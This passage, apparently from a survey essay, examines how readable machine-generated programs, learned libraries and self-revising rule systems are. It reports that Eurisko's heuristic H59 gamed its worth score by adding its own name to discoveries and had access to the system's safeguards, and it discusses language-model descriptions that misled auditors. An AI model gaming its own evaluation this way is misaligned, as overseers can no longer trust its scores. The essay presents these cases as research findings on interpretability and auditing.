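Before this method, users had to choose c themselves and usually kept it fixed. Programs still bloated if c was too small, and if it was too large, the search shrank them at the expense of the task. Poli and McPhee adjust c during the run and report tight control over average size, even when they let the target rise and fall. The optimisation software HeuristicLab includes a generalised version of the formula. The method controls only average length, so a twenty-node program can still consist mostly of introns.

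### Limits and quotas

The oldest way to control bloat, and still the most popular when Silva reviewed the methods, is to limit the depth of a program's tree. The usual limit is 17 levels, and when a child exceeds it, one of its parents takes its place. Langdon estimated that a typical population reaches this depth after about 12 generations, so the limit affects most of the run. It still allows programs that are hard to read, since a full binary tree with 17 levels has 131,071 nodes.

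Silva's own version starts with a low cap on depth and raises it only when a deeper program is the best so far. On four standard problems, it performed about as well as some of the best existing methods without adding any settings for the user to tune. One of the strongest of those methods was the double tournament, in which programs compete first on size and then on fitness, or the other way round. Another approach, operator equalisation, sets quotas for each range of sizes. Cartesian genetic programming avoids bloat by encoding each program in a fixed-length list of numbers, which, according to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), keeps the search within a bounded space.

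Shorter programs may also be more reliable on new data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives a limit on how much worse an evolved formula can do on new data than on the data it evolved on. One part of the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of tree structures the search may choose from. Bloat in effect enlarges that set, so it may increase the risk of overfitting. A size penalty or a depth cap keeps the set small, which is a reason to control size even if nobody reads the result. But *EvoSpeak* (2025) warns that strong limits can make the population less varied or discard useful pieces before the search can use them.

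### What remains after the dead code is gone

If bloat were all dead code, readers could delete it at the end. *Simplification of genetic programs* (Javed, Gobet and Lane, 2022) surveys ways to do this and divides them into exact methods, which preserve what the program does, and approximate methods, which may change it. In the eleven-node tree, an algebraic method turns x − x into 0, then 0 times anything into 0, then y + 0 into y, which leaves one node. These rules hold for every input, but the method removes only the redundancy that someone has written a rule for.

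Banzhaf and Bakurov simplify programs numerically. They run a program on its training data and record what every subtree returns. When two subtrees return the same values, the smaller one replaces the larger. This method can replace X + X + X with 3 × X without using any rules of algebra, even if the two expressions are in different branches. They use "genotype" for the tree that evolution works on and "phenotype" for the smaller program that determines its behaviour.

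In each of 30 runs, populations of 100 programs evolved for 100 generations with no limit on depth. The exact phenotypes were two to three times shorter than the genotypes. Approximate phenotypes, for which two subtrees only had to return similar values, were 10 to 20 times shorter. The average program in the population became more accurate, but the best ones became less accurate, and with rough approximation the best program hardly improved over the whole run. On one dataset, the rougher versions of a leading program shrank to a single node, which was easy to read but useless.

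The exact result is much less extreme than Langdon's 111 instructions out of 15,495. Langdon's program evolved for longer and had already solved its Boolean task perfectly, so almost all the code added after that was useless. A formula fitted to noisy measurements can always become slightly more accurate, and some of its extra code probably makes small corrections that an exact method cannot remove. Banzhaf and Bakurov found that the phenotypes also grew, though much more slowly than the genotypes, so deleting dead code only postpones the problem.

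Unlike algebraic rules, Banzhaf and Bakurov's method could hide important code from an auditor. In their method, "exact" means that the outputs match on the training data, after rounding to five decimals. The method could therefore remove a branch as ineffective because it acts only on inputs the training data doesn't include. An auditor who read the phenotype would then miss that branch, even if it was the one piece of code that mattered.

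Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues, in *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, show what it is like to read the code that remains. They evolved programs that find a number in a sorted list. Evolution had to write the body of a loop that runs only about log₂ n times for a list of n numbers, too few to check them one by one. In 35 of 50 runs it produced a program that made no mistakes on lists of up to 5,000 numbers. These programs had between 42 and 244 nodes. The researchers simplified one of them by hand from 50 nodes to 14. With clearer names and in Python, it looks like this:

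```python
mid = (low + high) // 2
guess = mid
if key > items[guess]:
    low = mid
    guess = high
else:
    high = mid
```

This is binary search, which halves the range at each step. The line `guess = high` handles the case where only two positions are left and the number is in the second. Without it, the program would never return the last position, because `mid` rounds down.

Automatic clean-up did less well. After the researchers applied their simplification rules to all 35 programs, each program still had between 17 and 175 nodes. They found the smaller programs quite easy to understand and the larger ones hard even to follow. One 23-node expression checked whether the number was larger than the current item and, if it wasn't, repeated the check up to three more times. A seven-node expression would have done the same. The rules didn't remove the repetition because they applied to each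 expression without its surroundings.

Wolfson and colleagues also built a tool that compares every expression in the 35 programs with every other and groups similar ones that recur across independent runs. Several of the groups corresponded to steps of binary search, such as lowering the upper end of the range when the number is smaller than the current item. But a person still had to work out what each group was for. The researchers already knew binary search and had given evolution the midpoint formula as a building block. An auditor facing an unfamiliar algorithm would lack both advantages. The researchers also point out that a complicated expression in evolved code may have no definable task, whereas one can usually say why such an expression is there in code that people write.

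### Few tests with human readers

Researchers often describe genetic programming as interpretable by nature, despite bloat. Javed and colleagues call it "inherently white-box", and Banzhaf and Bakurov contrast its models with the black boxes of deep learning. Every operation in an evolved tree does have a definite meaning, but this shows only that people could in principle work through the program.

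Researchers usually cite fewer nodes as evidence that a method makes programs more understandable. Javed and colleagues report that most of the simplification methods they reviewed measured complexity this way, and only two articles proposed running time instead. Sambo (2022) objects that size depends on how a program is represented, so it doesn't consistently capture complexity. For example, "not a" takes two nodes if the language has a NOT function and three if the expression has to be written as "a NAND a".

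Studies that ask readers are much rarer. Javed and colleagues describe one in which Virgolin and colleagues collected people's feedback on mathematical formulas, including how well people could simulate them, and trained a model to predict how interpretable people would find a formula. The search then optimized for predicted interpretability as well as accuracy. However, a short formula is much easier to judge than a program with 175 nodes.

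*EvoSpeak* accepts that evolved rules are interpretable in principle but often too large and deeply nested for people to follow. It proposes using a language model to explain them in plain words. This could help someone navigate a large rule tree, but the explanation could be wrong, which is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

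## Program synthesis that builds its own library

Evolved programs bloat partly because the standard search doesn't reward short code. A library-learning system, by contrast, writes programs, turns recurring fragments into reusable functions, and keeps a function only if it shortens the code as a whole. If size were the main obstacle to reading machine-written programs, these systems should produce much more readable code than genetic programming does.

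### Searching a small language

In program synthesis from examples, a task is a handful of inputs with the outputs they should produce, such as [3, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 3]. Engineers supply a small language for the domain, with a limited set of built-in functions called primitives. The simplest synthesiser tries all the shortest programs in this language, then slightly longer ones, until one of them gets every example right. (When the programs are sets of logical rules, researchers call this inductive logic programming.)

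The number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. With b choices for each symbol and d symbols in the program, there are roughly b^d candidates. If sorting a list takes 32 symbols in a language with 10 choices per symbol, there are 10³² candidates. If a richer language offers 30 choices per symbol but can express the same program in 5 symbols, there are only about 24 million.

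A library-learning system extends its own programming language. It solves the tasks it can, finds code fragments that recur across the solutions, turns them into functions, and searches again with the larger language. Tasks it couldn't solve before may now have short solutions, which supply new fragments for the next round.

### The price of a function

To decide which fragments deserve to become functions, most of these systems minimise description length, the amount of text or information needed to write something down:

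total = length of the library + sum of the lengths of the programs written with it

Suppose a 10-node fragment appears in three programs. Written out each time, it costs 30 nodes. As a function, it costs 10 nodes for the body, 1 for the name in the definition and 1 for each of three calls, or 14 in all. If only one program used it, the function would cost 12 nodes instead of 10 and wouldn't be worth defining. In general, a fragment of s nodes that appears k times is worth defining when s × k > s + 1 + k, which simplifies to

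(s − 1) × (k − 1) > 2

Like parsimony pressure, this penalizes size, but it counts a repeated fragment only once. The inequality depends only on size and frequency, so a fragment can pass even if it matches no idea that people have a word for.

Many systems count bits instead of nodes. A symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one of 16 equally likely symbols takes 4 bits. If the library grows until there are 32 equally likely symbols, each takes 5 bits. This makes every program slightly longer in bits, so the system is less likely to add functions it rarely needs.

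### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents the system that much later work builds on. The system repeats three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve its tasks, and a neural network suggests which functions to try first. In the abstraction phase, it looks for functions that shorten the solutions. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network on old solutions and on new problems that it makes up by running random programs from the library.

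The abstraction phase can find patterns that aren't visible in the programs' text. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder rewrites both in many equivalent ways until they share a fragment, `map`, the standard function for applying an operation to each item of a list. The search allows about 10¹⁴ rewrites of these two short programs, so DreamCoder stores the rewrites in a compressed form that it can compute in minutes.

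Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains: list processing, text editing, drawing, building block towers, text patterns, curve fitting, physics formulas and basic recursive programming. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, given ten minutes per problem. It learned 93% of 60 physical laws and identities from numerical data, after first building functions for vector operations. It also solved 20 introductory programming exercises, starting from little more than the primitives of a 1959 programming language. In doing so it reinvented much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, though this took about five days on 64 processors.

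DreamCoder's sorting program is the best example of how readable its programs can be. The system learned to filter a list, used that to find the maximum, used the maximum to find the nth largest number, and then sorted a list by taking the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The resulting program has five function calls. Written in the original primitives, it would have 32, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find that version.

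They argue that such layers make the system's knowledge naturally interpretable, because each layer is code defined in terms of earlier code. This is convincing for sorting, where every layer is an operation programmers already know. But across domains, deeper libraries also correlated with solving more tasks (r = 0.79), so the system may benefit from adding layers whether or not a reader recognises what they contain.

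### Faster compression with Stitch

Rewriting programs in every equivalent way was too slow for large collections of code. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced Stitch, which builds candidate functions directly. In one of their examples, three programs contain these fragments:

```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)
3 + x * (2 + 1)
```

Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in step by step. The pattern `3 + ?` matches all three fragments, and so does the finished function `fn0(a, b) = 3 + a * b`. Filling in a gap can only reduce the number of places where a pattern matches, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completion of a pattern could save. If that is less than the best function found so far saves, Stitch drops the pattern and all its completions.

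On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, used about a hundredth of the memory and usually compressed the code at least as well. In larger collections of drawing and building programs, its functions made unseen programs between 2.55 and 11.57 times shorter on average, depending on the domain. Stitch adds one function at a time and rewrites all the programs before looking for the next, so later functions often call earlier ones. It names the functions only by number, such as `fn_42`.

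### One learned function, unfolded

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, combine Stitch with a language model that writes programs and then names the functions Stitch extracts. They print whole libraries, including ten functions for editing words. Here is one of these, `fn_51`, with the functions it depends on. The argument names are additions, and some primitives have plainer names than in the original:

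```
fn_51(a, b, word)     = fn_46(word, fn_44(word, b, a), not(fn_42))
fn_46(word, new, pat) = if(match(pat, first(split('.', word))), new, word)
fn_44(word, b, a)     = join(prepend(a, prepend(b, rest(split('.', word)))))
fn_42                 = or('a', or('e', or('i', or('o', 'u'))))
```

In this language `'.'` stands for any letter, so `split('.', word)` breaks a word into its letters. `fn_42` matches a vowel. `fn_44` replaces the first letter of a word with `a` and `b`. `fn_46` returns a new word if the first letter of the old one fits a pattern, and otherwise returns the old one. So `fn_51` replaces the first letter with `a` and `b` if that letter is a consonant. If `a` is "i" and `b` is "q", it turns "table" into "iqable" and leaves "apple" unchanged.

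The original is harder to read because it numbers each function's arguments, starting from the last, so `$0` is the word in `fn_51`, the pattern in `fn_46` and the first piece of inserted text in `fn_44`.

The definition of `fn_51` has 8 symbols, compared with 26 if written entirely in primitives. But a reader new to the library must read all four definitions, 35 symbols in total, to learn what it does. The library saves reading only if the reader already knows the lower functions or will meet them again. That is likely for someone who reviews the whole collection, since checking `fn_42` once covers every program that uses it, but less likely for someone who opens one file to investigate a fault.

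### What the names changed

Grand and colleagues first gave the language model Stitch's functions without names, expecting them to help it solve new tasks. On average, the model did worse than with no learned functions. They then had another language model write a name and a short description for each function, based on its code and examples of its use. The table shows the share of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

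| Tasks | No learned functions | Numbered functions | Named and described functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing words | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Questions about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Names recovered less than half of the loss in word editing, most of it in scene questions and none of it in drawing. The full system also runs a conventional search. On word editing and scene questions, it did slightly better than a language model with the same search but no library. On drawing it did clearly better (49% against 38%), though its runs varied widely. The reader in these experiments was a language model, but people would probably have the same difficulty. A programmer can use `vowel_regex` immediately but has to look up `fn_42`.

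Giving a function a name instead of a number adds the risk that the name is wrong. Grand and colleagues report various unclear or incorrect descriptions but don't say how common they were. In the word-editing library they print, which comes from their best run, six of the ten descriptions say that the code splits text at periods, when it splits text into letters. A seventh says that a function reverses the order of the pieces, but the function only replaces the last letter of a word.

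Some of these mistakes would seriously mislead an auditor. The language model gave `fn_44` the name `replace_first_occurrence` and described it as replacing the first occurrence of one piece of text with another. By that description, "table", "b" and "x" should give "taxle", but the code gives "xbable". In the library for scenes, `filter_by_material` selects objects of whatever material the caller asks for, while `filter_objects_by_material` always selects metal ones, although its description mentions "the specified material". Errors can also spread, because the model documents functions in order and receives its earlier names as input when it writes later ones.

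GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote these descriptions, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But LILO doesn't check whether a description matches the code, and Grand and colleagues leave that to future work. LILO also rebuilds its library from the original primitives in every round, which lets it discard poor functions. Many functions survive, but a reader can't assume that `fn_51` is the same function from one round to the next.

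When Grand and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the library functions, only 19% of its 5,250 proposals were valid expressions, and the valid ones barely shortened the programs. They therefore left compression to Stitch. In LILO, Stitch chooses the functions without regard to meaning, and a language model then has to work out what they mean and name them.

### Tests with people

*TroVE* (2024) reports the most direct test with human readers. In its system, a language model builds a toolbox of functions as it answers questions. Six people judged whether the system's solutions to 100 questions about tables were correct. The solutions used primitives alone, functions made for a single question, or functions from the shared toolbox.

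Both kinds of function made people 13 to 14% more accurate. Toolbox functions also reduced the average time per solution by 31%, to 17.5 seconds, but functions made for a single question increased it by 20%. This fits the arithmetic of `fn_51`, since a reader spends time learning a definition and recovers that time only if it is useful again. The test had six readers and used solutions that take under half a minute to check, so it provides little evidence about deep libraries, where one function calls another that calls a third.

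In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared description length with people's preferences in ordinary Python. They point out that the shortest program can be incomprehensible, as in Perl golf, where programmers compete to use as few characters as possible. Their system, Librarian, therefore measures length by how predictable the code is to a language model, so a long conventional line can take fewer bits than a short cryptic one.

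Four of the researchers compared pairs of rewritten programs for 19 cases without knowing the scores. Their preferences agreed best with this measure, although counting tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) also matched them reasonably well. Their instructions were to give most weight to whether the functions were reusable, so the result reflects good design more than ease of understanding. Even so, 38% of the functions in Librarian's libraries were used only once.

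Some evidence suggests that compression finds the concepts people use. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), patterns that people described briefly also had short programs once DreamCoder had learned a library. *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure* (2022) reports that people's words for the parts of objects balance short descriptions against a small vocabulary, much as the library-learning objective does.

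But people also think about what they will need next. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 people built patterns on a grid and could save any intermediate shape for later use. When each new pattern extended an earlier one, a DreamCoder-style algorithm saved shapes about as useful as theirs. When groups of four patterns shared a hidden part, people's shapes were more useful over the whole series than the algorithm's or GPT-5.2's. A function that best compresses existing code may therefore not be one a person would have chosen to define, which would make it harder to name.

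### Larger languages and doubts about reuse

Recent work has extended library learning beyond lists and drawings. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) searches for a whole language in which every task has some solution, instead of compressing solutions it has already found. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies DreamCoder's objective to descriptions of everyday events. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) applies the same objective to robot control and admits a function only if it saves enough description length and preserves the robot's performance. It found a library of three functions for one part of its task language. These are easy to read, but they explain only a little of what the robot does, because it also depends on a neural network with 188 million parameters.

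Researchers disagree about whether language models reuse what they put in a library. This matters for readability because a function that nothing calls again is just one more definition to read. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE and LEGO-Prover, a system that collects lemmas for mathematical proofs, and found that neither directly reused the tools it learned. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined LEGO-Prover more closely in *LLM Library Learning Fails* and argued that such systems need comparisons with equal computing budgets, because otherwise the effect of extra computation could be mistaken for a benefit of the library.

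Coding agents based on early-2025 models had similar trouble when Kovačič and colleagues asked them to merge related projects into a shared library. In all 12 collections of projects for which the researchers list results, description length rose to between 1.2 and 9.1 times the original. Sometimes an agent wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same code again instead of calling it. Newer agents may do better, but stronger models don't always write shorter code. In *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence*, language models wrote and revised programs that assign molecules to classes, and the more powerful models typically wrote longer and more complex programs.

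*VeriBase* (2026) builds libraries of theorems about what reusable pieces of code do, to help prove that software is correct. These theorems could also help with misleading names. A theorem that `fn_44` always keeps everything after the first letter would be harder to write than a name, but a computer could check it against the code. The reader would still have to understand the theorem and notice anything important it leaves out.

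## Rule systems that learn and revise their own rules

A learned function such as `fn_51` runs only where other code calls it, so a reader can follow the calls. A rule instead applies whenever its conditions hold, and any other rule may have made them hold. The behaviour of the whole set can therefore be hard to work out even when every rule is a plain sentence.

### How a correct rule can break another one

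A typical rule system keeps a list of facts. It repeatedly finds every rule whose conditions match the facts, picks one, and adds that rule's conclusion to the list. The new fact may satisfy the conditions of other rules, which is known as chaining. The policy for picking among the matching rules is called conflict resolution. Some systems pick the first matching rule, while others pick the most specific one or the one with the best record.

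Suppose the shop that pays refunds starts with three rules. Its system picks the highest matching rule it hasn't used yet, and stops when it pays or refuses.

```
1. more than 3 claims this year  →  customer is high-risk
2. customer is high-risk         →  refuse the refund
3. item arrived broken           →  pay the refund
```

A customer reports a broken kettle. It is her first claim this year, so only rule 3 matches and the shop pays. But imagine that the courier had also lost three of her parcels earlier in the year, and that the shop had already added this rule so that nobody would miss out on compensation:

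```
4. courier lost a parcel  →  record a claim for the customer
```

The kettle is now her fourth claim, so rule 1 marks her as high-risk and rule 2 refuses the refund before rule 3 is applied. Rule 4 is correct, since she was entitled to those claims, and rule 3 hasn't changed, but she no longer gets a refund under it. Moving rule 3 to the top would fix this case, but it would also refund a customer who reports a broken item every week. A better fix is to stop counting lost parcels in rule 1, but nobody would think of that from reading rule 4 alone.

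### XCON's 6,200 rules

Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule system named XCON to configure its computers. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it became harder and harder to change, and the company designed a new rule language, RIME, for writing XCON's successor.

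A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but anyone who edits a rule has to know which ones do. XCON was an easy case in one respect, because people wrote its rules and could in principle explain them. *Maintaining an expert system for the Hubble Space Telescope ground support* describes a system that turned astronomers' descriptions of their observations into detailed parameters for planning. The dependencies between its rules became a maintenance problem once its original developer no longer ran it. A system that writes its own rules starts out without a developer who remembers why each rule is there.

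### Eurisko's rules about rules

The best-known early system of this kind grew out of AM, a program Douglas Lenat presented in 1976 that searched for interesting mathematical concepts. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short piece of Lisp code, changed the code, and examined the result. For example, the definition of a set of sets tests whether something is a set and whether all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in that test gives the definition of a list of lists. AM arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes through such steps.

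As AM built on its own concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its changes produced fewer useful concepts. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes AM's successor, Eurisko, which could also revise its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided the search. One heuristic that Eurisko found was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if the program would need the inverse even once.

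At first, each Eurisko heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and either could be more than a page of Lisp. When Eurisko changed this code, it almost always produced useless rules. Lenat therefore split the code into many small labelled slots. For instance, many rules ended by printing something, so he created a slot named `ThenFinallyPrint`. The average code per slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko's changes began to produce good rules. Small labelled parts presumably help a human reader too, though the reader has to learn the labels, and Eurisko needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

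In a typical revision, Eurisko changed one word of a heuristic, replacing AND with OR in the part that tested whether the heuristic might be relevant. The new version passed this first test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote a new heuristic against replacing AND with OR in the conditions of heuristics.

Eurisko also gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000. One of the first that it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat read it and could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system couldn't modify.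 H59 is an early example of a hidden shortcut, and Eurisko's own author could not find it by reading the rule, even though the system's rules were short and labelled.

Another rule was sound, but Eurisko derived it from a mistake. Eurisko designed fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and ships with energy guns kept losing, mainly because opponents could buy enough armour to make the guns harmless. Eurisko instead attributed the losses to the guns' inability to hit anything at long range, and concluded that a weapon with such a gap is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat considers this a good heuristic anyway, but someone who read only the rule couldn't tell that the losses behind it were mainly due to armour.

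Eurisko's fleets won national Traveller tournaments in 1981 and 1982, after about 1,300 hours of computing. Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, roughly a hundred times in all, and removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable. He credits the win 60% to himself and 40% to the program. One person could keep up with Eurisko because it was slow; about 500 hours of work on mathematics, for example, produced 11 valuable new heuristics.

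Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its main loop, but he writes that this "has always resulted in bugs". It did a little better elsewhere in its code when it swapped a strict equality test for a looser one, or the reverse. Most of these swaps were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements.

### How well people could understand AM

Few people could read AM or Eurisko, so most relied on Lenat's descriptions. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They used AM as an example of AI research that produces large, impressive programs without always clearly stating the theory behind them.

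Lenat agreed with his critics' general point about standards of reporting. He argued that his account can't have been too sloppy, because they had guessed correctly how the code worked where he had left it unclear. But he explained that some of the rules he had listed separately were a single block of code in the program, so AM's 243 published rules corresponded to about 150 actual ones, some of them very large. He also accepted that the obscure parts were central to AM's success, because they dealt with how it wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs.

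The differences between AM's description and its code affected what people thought AM could do.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko and looked closely at CANONIZE, the rule behind AM's step from sets to numbers. In Lenat's description, CANONIZE takes two relations, one more general than the other, and finds a standard form for the objects they compare. Given "same length" and "equal", it replaced every item in a list with the same mark, which made lists of equal length identical. Lenat named the resulting rows of marks "Numbers".

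The English description sounds like a general method for finding abstractions. According to Haase, the code recognised only a few fixed cases, such as adding or reordering the items of a list, and could not work on the concepts it produced. AM used it once. Like LILO's misleading function names, the English description would have led a reader to expect much more than the code did.

People can now compare Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko with the programs' source code. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding both programs in a public archive of old Stanford files in November 2023, although Lenat had said he kept no copies. Another programmer has since run Eurisko almost unchanged. White_Flame describes the code as "dense and often uncommented".

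### Populations of overlapping rules

Learning classifier systems revise their rules continuously, without anyone removing bad rules by hand. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) outlines XCS, the most prominent of these systems. XCS keeps a population of if-then rules and estimates how much reward each rule's action will bring. For every input, it combines the estimates of the matching rules to choose an action. It then uses the actual reward to update the rules that proposed this action, and an evolutionary search creates new rules from the better ones.

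The 6-multiplexer from Langdon's experiments shows what such a population looks like. The first two digits form the address, and a # stands for either 0 or 1.

```
001###  →  1
01#1##  →  1
0#11##  →  1
```

In the first rule, the address 00 selects the third digit, which is 1. In the second, 01 selects the fourth digit, which is also 1. The third rule is also always right, but the first two already cover every input it matches. Eight rules like the first two are enough for the whole problem.

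Compaction removes redundant rules after training without lowering accuracy. *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* (2022) explains that systems like XCS don't penalise large populations of rules during training because they often help the system learn. Pittsburgh-style systems evolve complete rule sets and can reward smaller ones directly.

Overlapping rules are less informative individually because XCS averages their estimates for each action, giving fitter rules more weight. Suppose one rule estimates a reward of 80 for paying a refund and another estimates 70 for refusing it, so XCS pays. If a new rule of equal weight estimates 40 for paying, the average for paying drops to 60 and XCS refuses, although neither old rule has changed.

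Real populations are much larger. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) tests versions of UCS, a relative of XCS. On three of its datasets, the populations averaged between 245 and 1,938 rules before compaction, depending on the dataset and the form of the rules. The paper notes that far fewer rules take part in any one decision, so users can concentrate on those. An auditor still has to search the whole set, as with Rudin's loan conditions.

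*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) compares several rule systems that predict numbers. XCSF, a version of XCS built for this task, had 1,898 rules on one dataset without compaction. SupRB-ES, which selects a small final set of rules, averaged between 5.5 and 45.7 rules across six datasets. The two systems learn differently, so compaction alone might not shrink XCSF's rule set as much.

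Rule counts can also mislead. KACS, the new system in the same paper, had 1,927 rules on the dataset where XCSF had 1,898, but each KACS rule uses only one number. The rules belong to (n + 1)(2n + 1) small models, where n is the number of inputs. Four inputs require 45 models, some of which process the results of others. Each rule is easy to read, but tracing a prediction through all the models is hard. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) also notes that a rule is harder to understand if its conclusion is a neural network instead of a constant or a linear formula. This supports Lipton's objection that being made of rules doesn't make a model interpretable.

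### Whether learned rules teach people anything

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning that requires more than symbolic form. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, summarises his standard as requiring an ultra-strong learner to improve its predictions, express what it has learned in symbols, and make people better at the task after they study the result. The usual claim that evolved programs are inherently interpretable concerns only the second requirement.

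The third requirement is measurable:

effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

If people classify 80% of new cases correctly with the explanation and 65% without it, the effect is 15 percentage points. A negative effect means people classified fewer cases correctly with the explanation than without it.

Muggleton and colleagues tested how well people understood programs from inductive logic programming. Their first experiment compared logic programs with and without invented predicates, which are helper concepts that the learning system defines for itself. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained anonymous symbols. So people had trouble similar to the trouble language models had with numbered functions in LILO.

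The second experiment was more encouraging. Muggleton and colleagues found that participants could not learn a certain relational concept from examples, but could correctly apply the definition that a system named Metagol had learned. Reading a machine's program can therefore help people use some concepts that they cannot work out from the data. But the experiment did not test whether people could notice an incorrect definition, which an auditor needs to do.

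### Explanations that made players worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) looked for both benefits and harms from machine-learned explanations. Their system learned to win at noughts and crosses and produced a short logic program for positions that the player could win in one, two or three moves. The program defines a pair as two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

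Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game. In the Island Game, players take turns claiming nine territories, and they win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

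Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone was told which moves were right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had translated from the learned rules with some manual adjustments. The main analysis covers 58 online workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

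| Position | Learned rule in plain words | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Leave yourself two pairs and your opponent none | Better than the other group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can use the two-move rule | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

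The three-move rule is correct and isn't much harder to read than the others. But it relies on chaining, so a player has to apply the two-move rule to a position that doesn't exist yet.

Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if people can take in the whole program and if using it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails the second condition, since it merely restates how to win. For the first condition, they count how many programs a learner would have to choose among. With m templates for rules, p predicates and at most j conditions per rule, there are up to

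mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

programs of n rules. In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each rule multiplies the number by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules allow 1,024 programs and four allow about a million. Written out in full, the three-move strategy has seven rules, which allow about 34 billion.

When participants described their strategies, the online workers struggled with more than two rules and the students with more than four. Nobody described the three-move strategy well. However, Ai and colleagues took the limits of two and four from the same experiment they used to confirm the theory, so the exact numbers need an independent test. The main analysis also included only nine students, too few for a firm conclusion.

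The team later taught people to sort efficiently, varying the order in which it introduced the concepts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports evidence that explanations from learned rules improved people's strategies. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues study explanations that an AI system generates automatically.

### What may slow readers down

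*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) gave people rules about the habits of imaginary aliens and asked them to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. The experiments varied the size of the rule set, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. One rule introduced the concept "windy", defined as the alien checking the news or coughing, and later rules used the word.

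A new concept makes the other rules shorter but gives the reader one more idea to keep in mind. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the researchers expected people to take longer as the number of new concepts grew. They also compared naming a recurring combination of conditions with writing it out each time, and expected the named version to be quicker. Library learning also trades additional concepts for shorter programs, but it measures length instead of the reader's time.

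Even a small model that people can simulate may not help them make decisions. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing participants a transparent formula with few features made no difference to how closely they followed it when doing so would have improved their estimates.

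## Evolved programs that are readable but hard to explain

In recent evolutionary searches, a language model writes the new programs. The results look more like Python that a colleague might have written than the tangled trees of genetic programming. Most of these programs are easy to follow line by line, but following the lines doesn't always help people explain what a program does.

### How a language model varies a program

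FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, starts from a program that people have mostly written and evolves a single function in it. In each round, it puts two earlier versions of the function, usually good ones, in a prompt as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the better one second. It then adds the first line of `priority_v2`, and the language model writes the rest. FunSearch runs the new version on test inputs and, if the output is valid, stores the version with its score so that later prompts can include it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from the model for their results.

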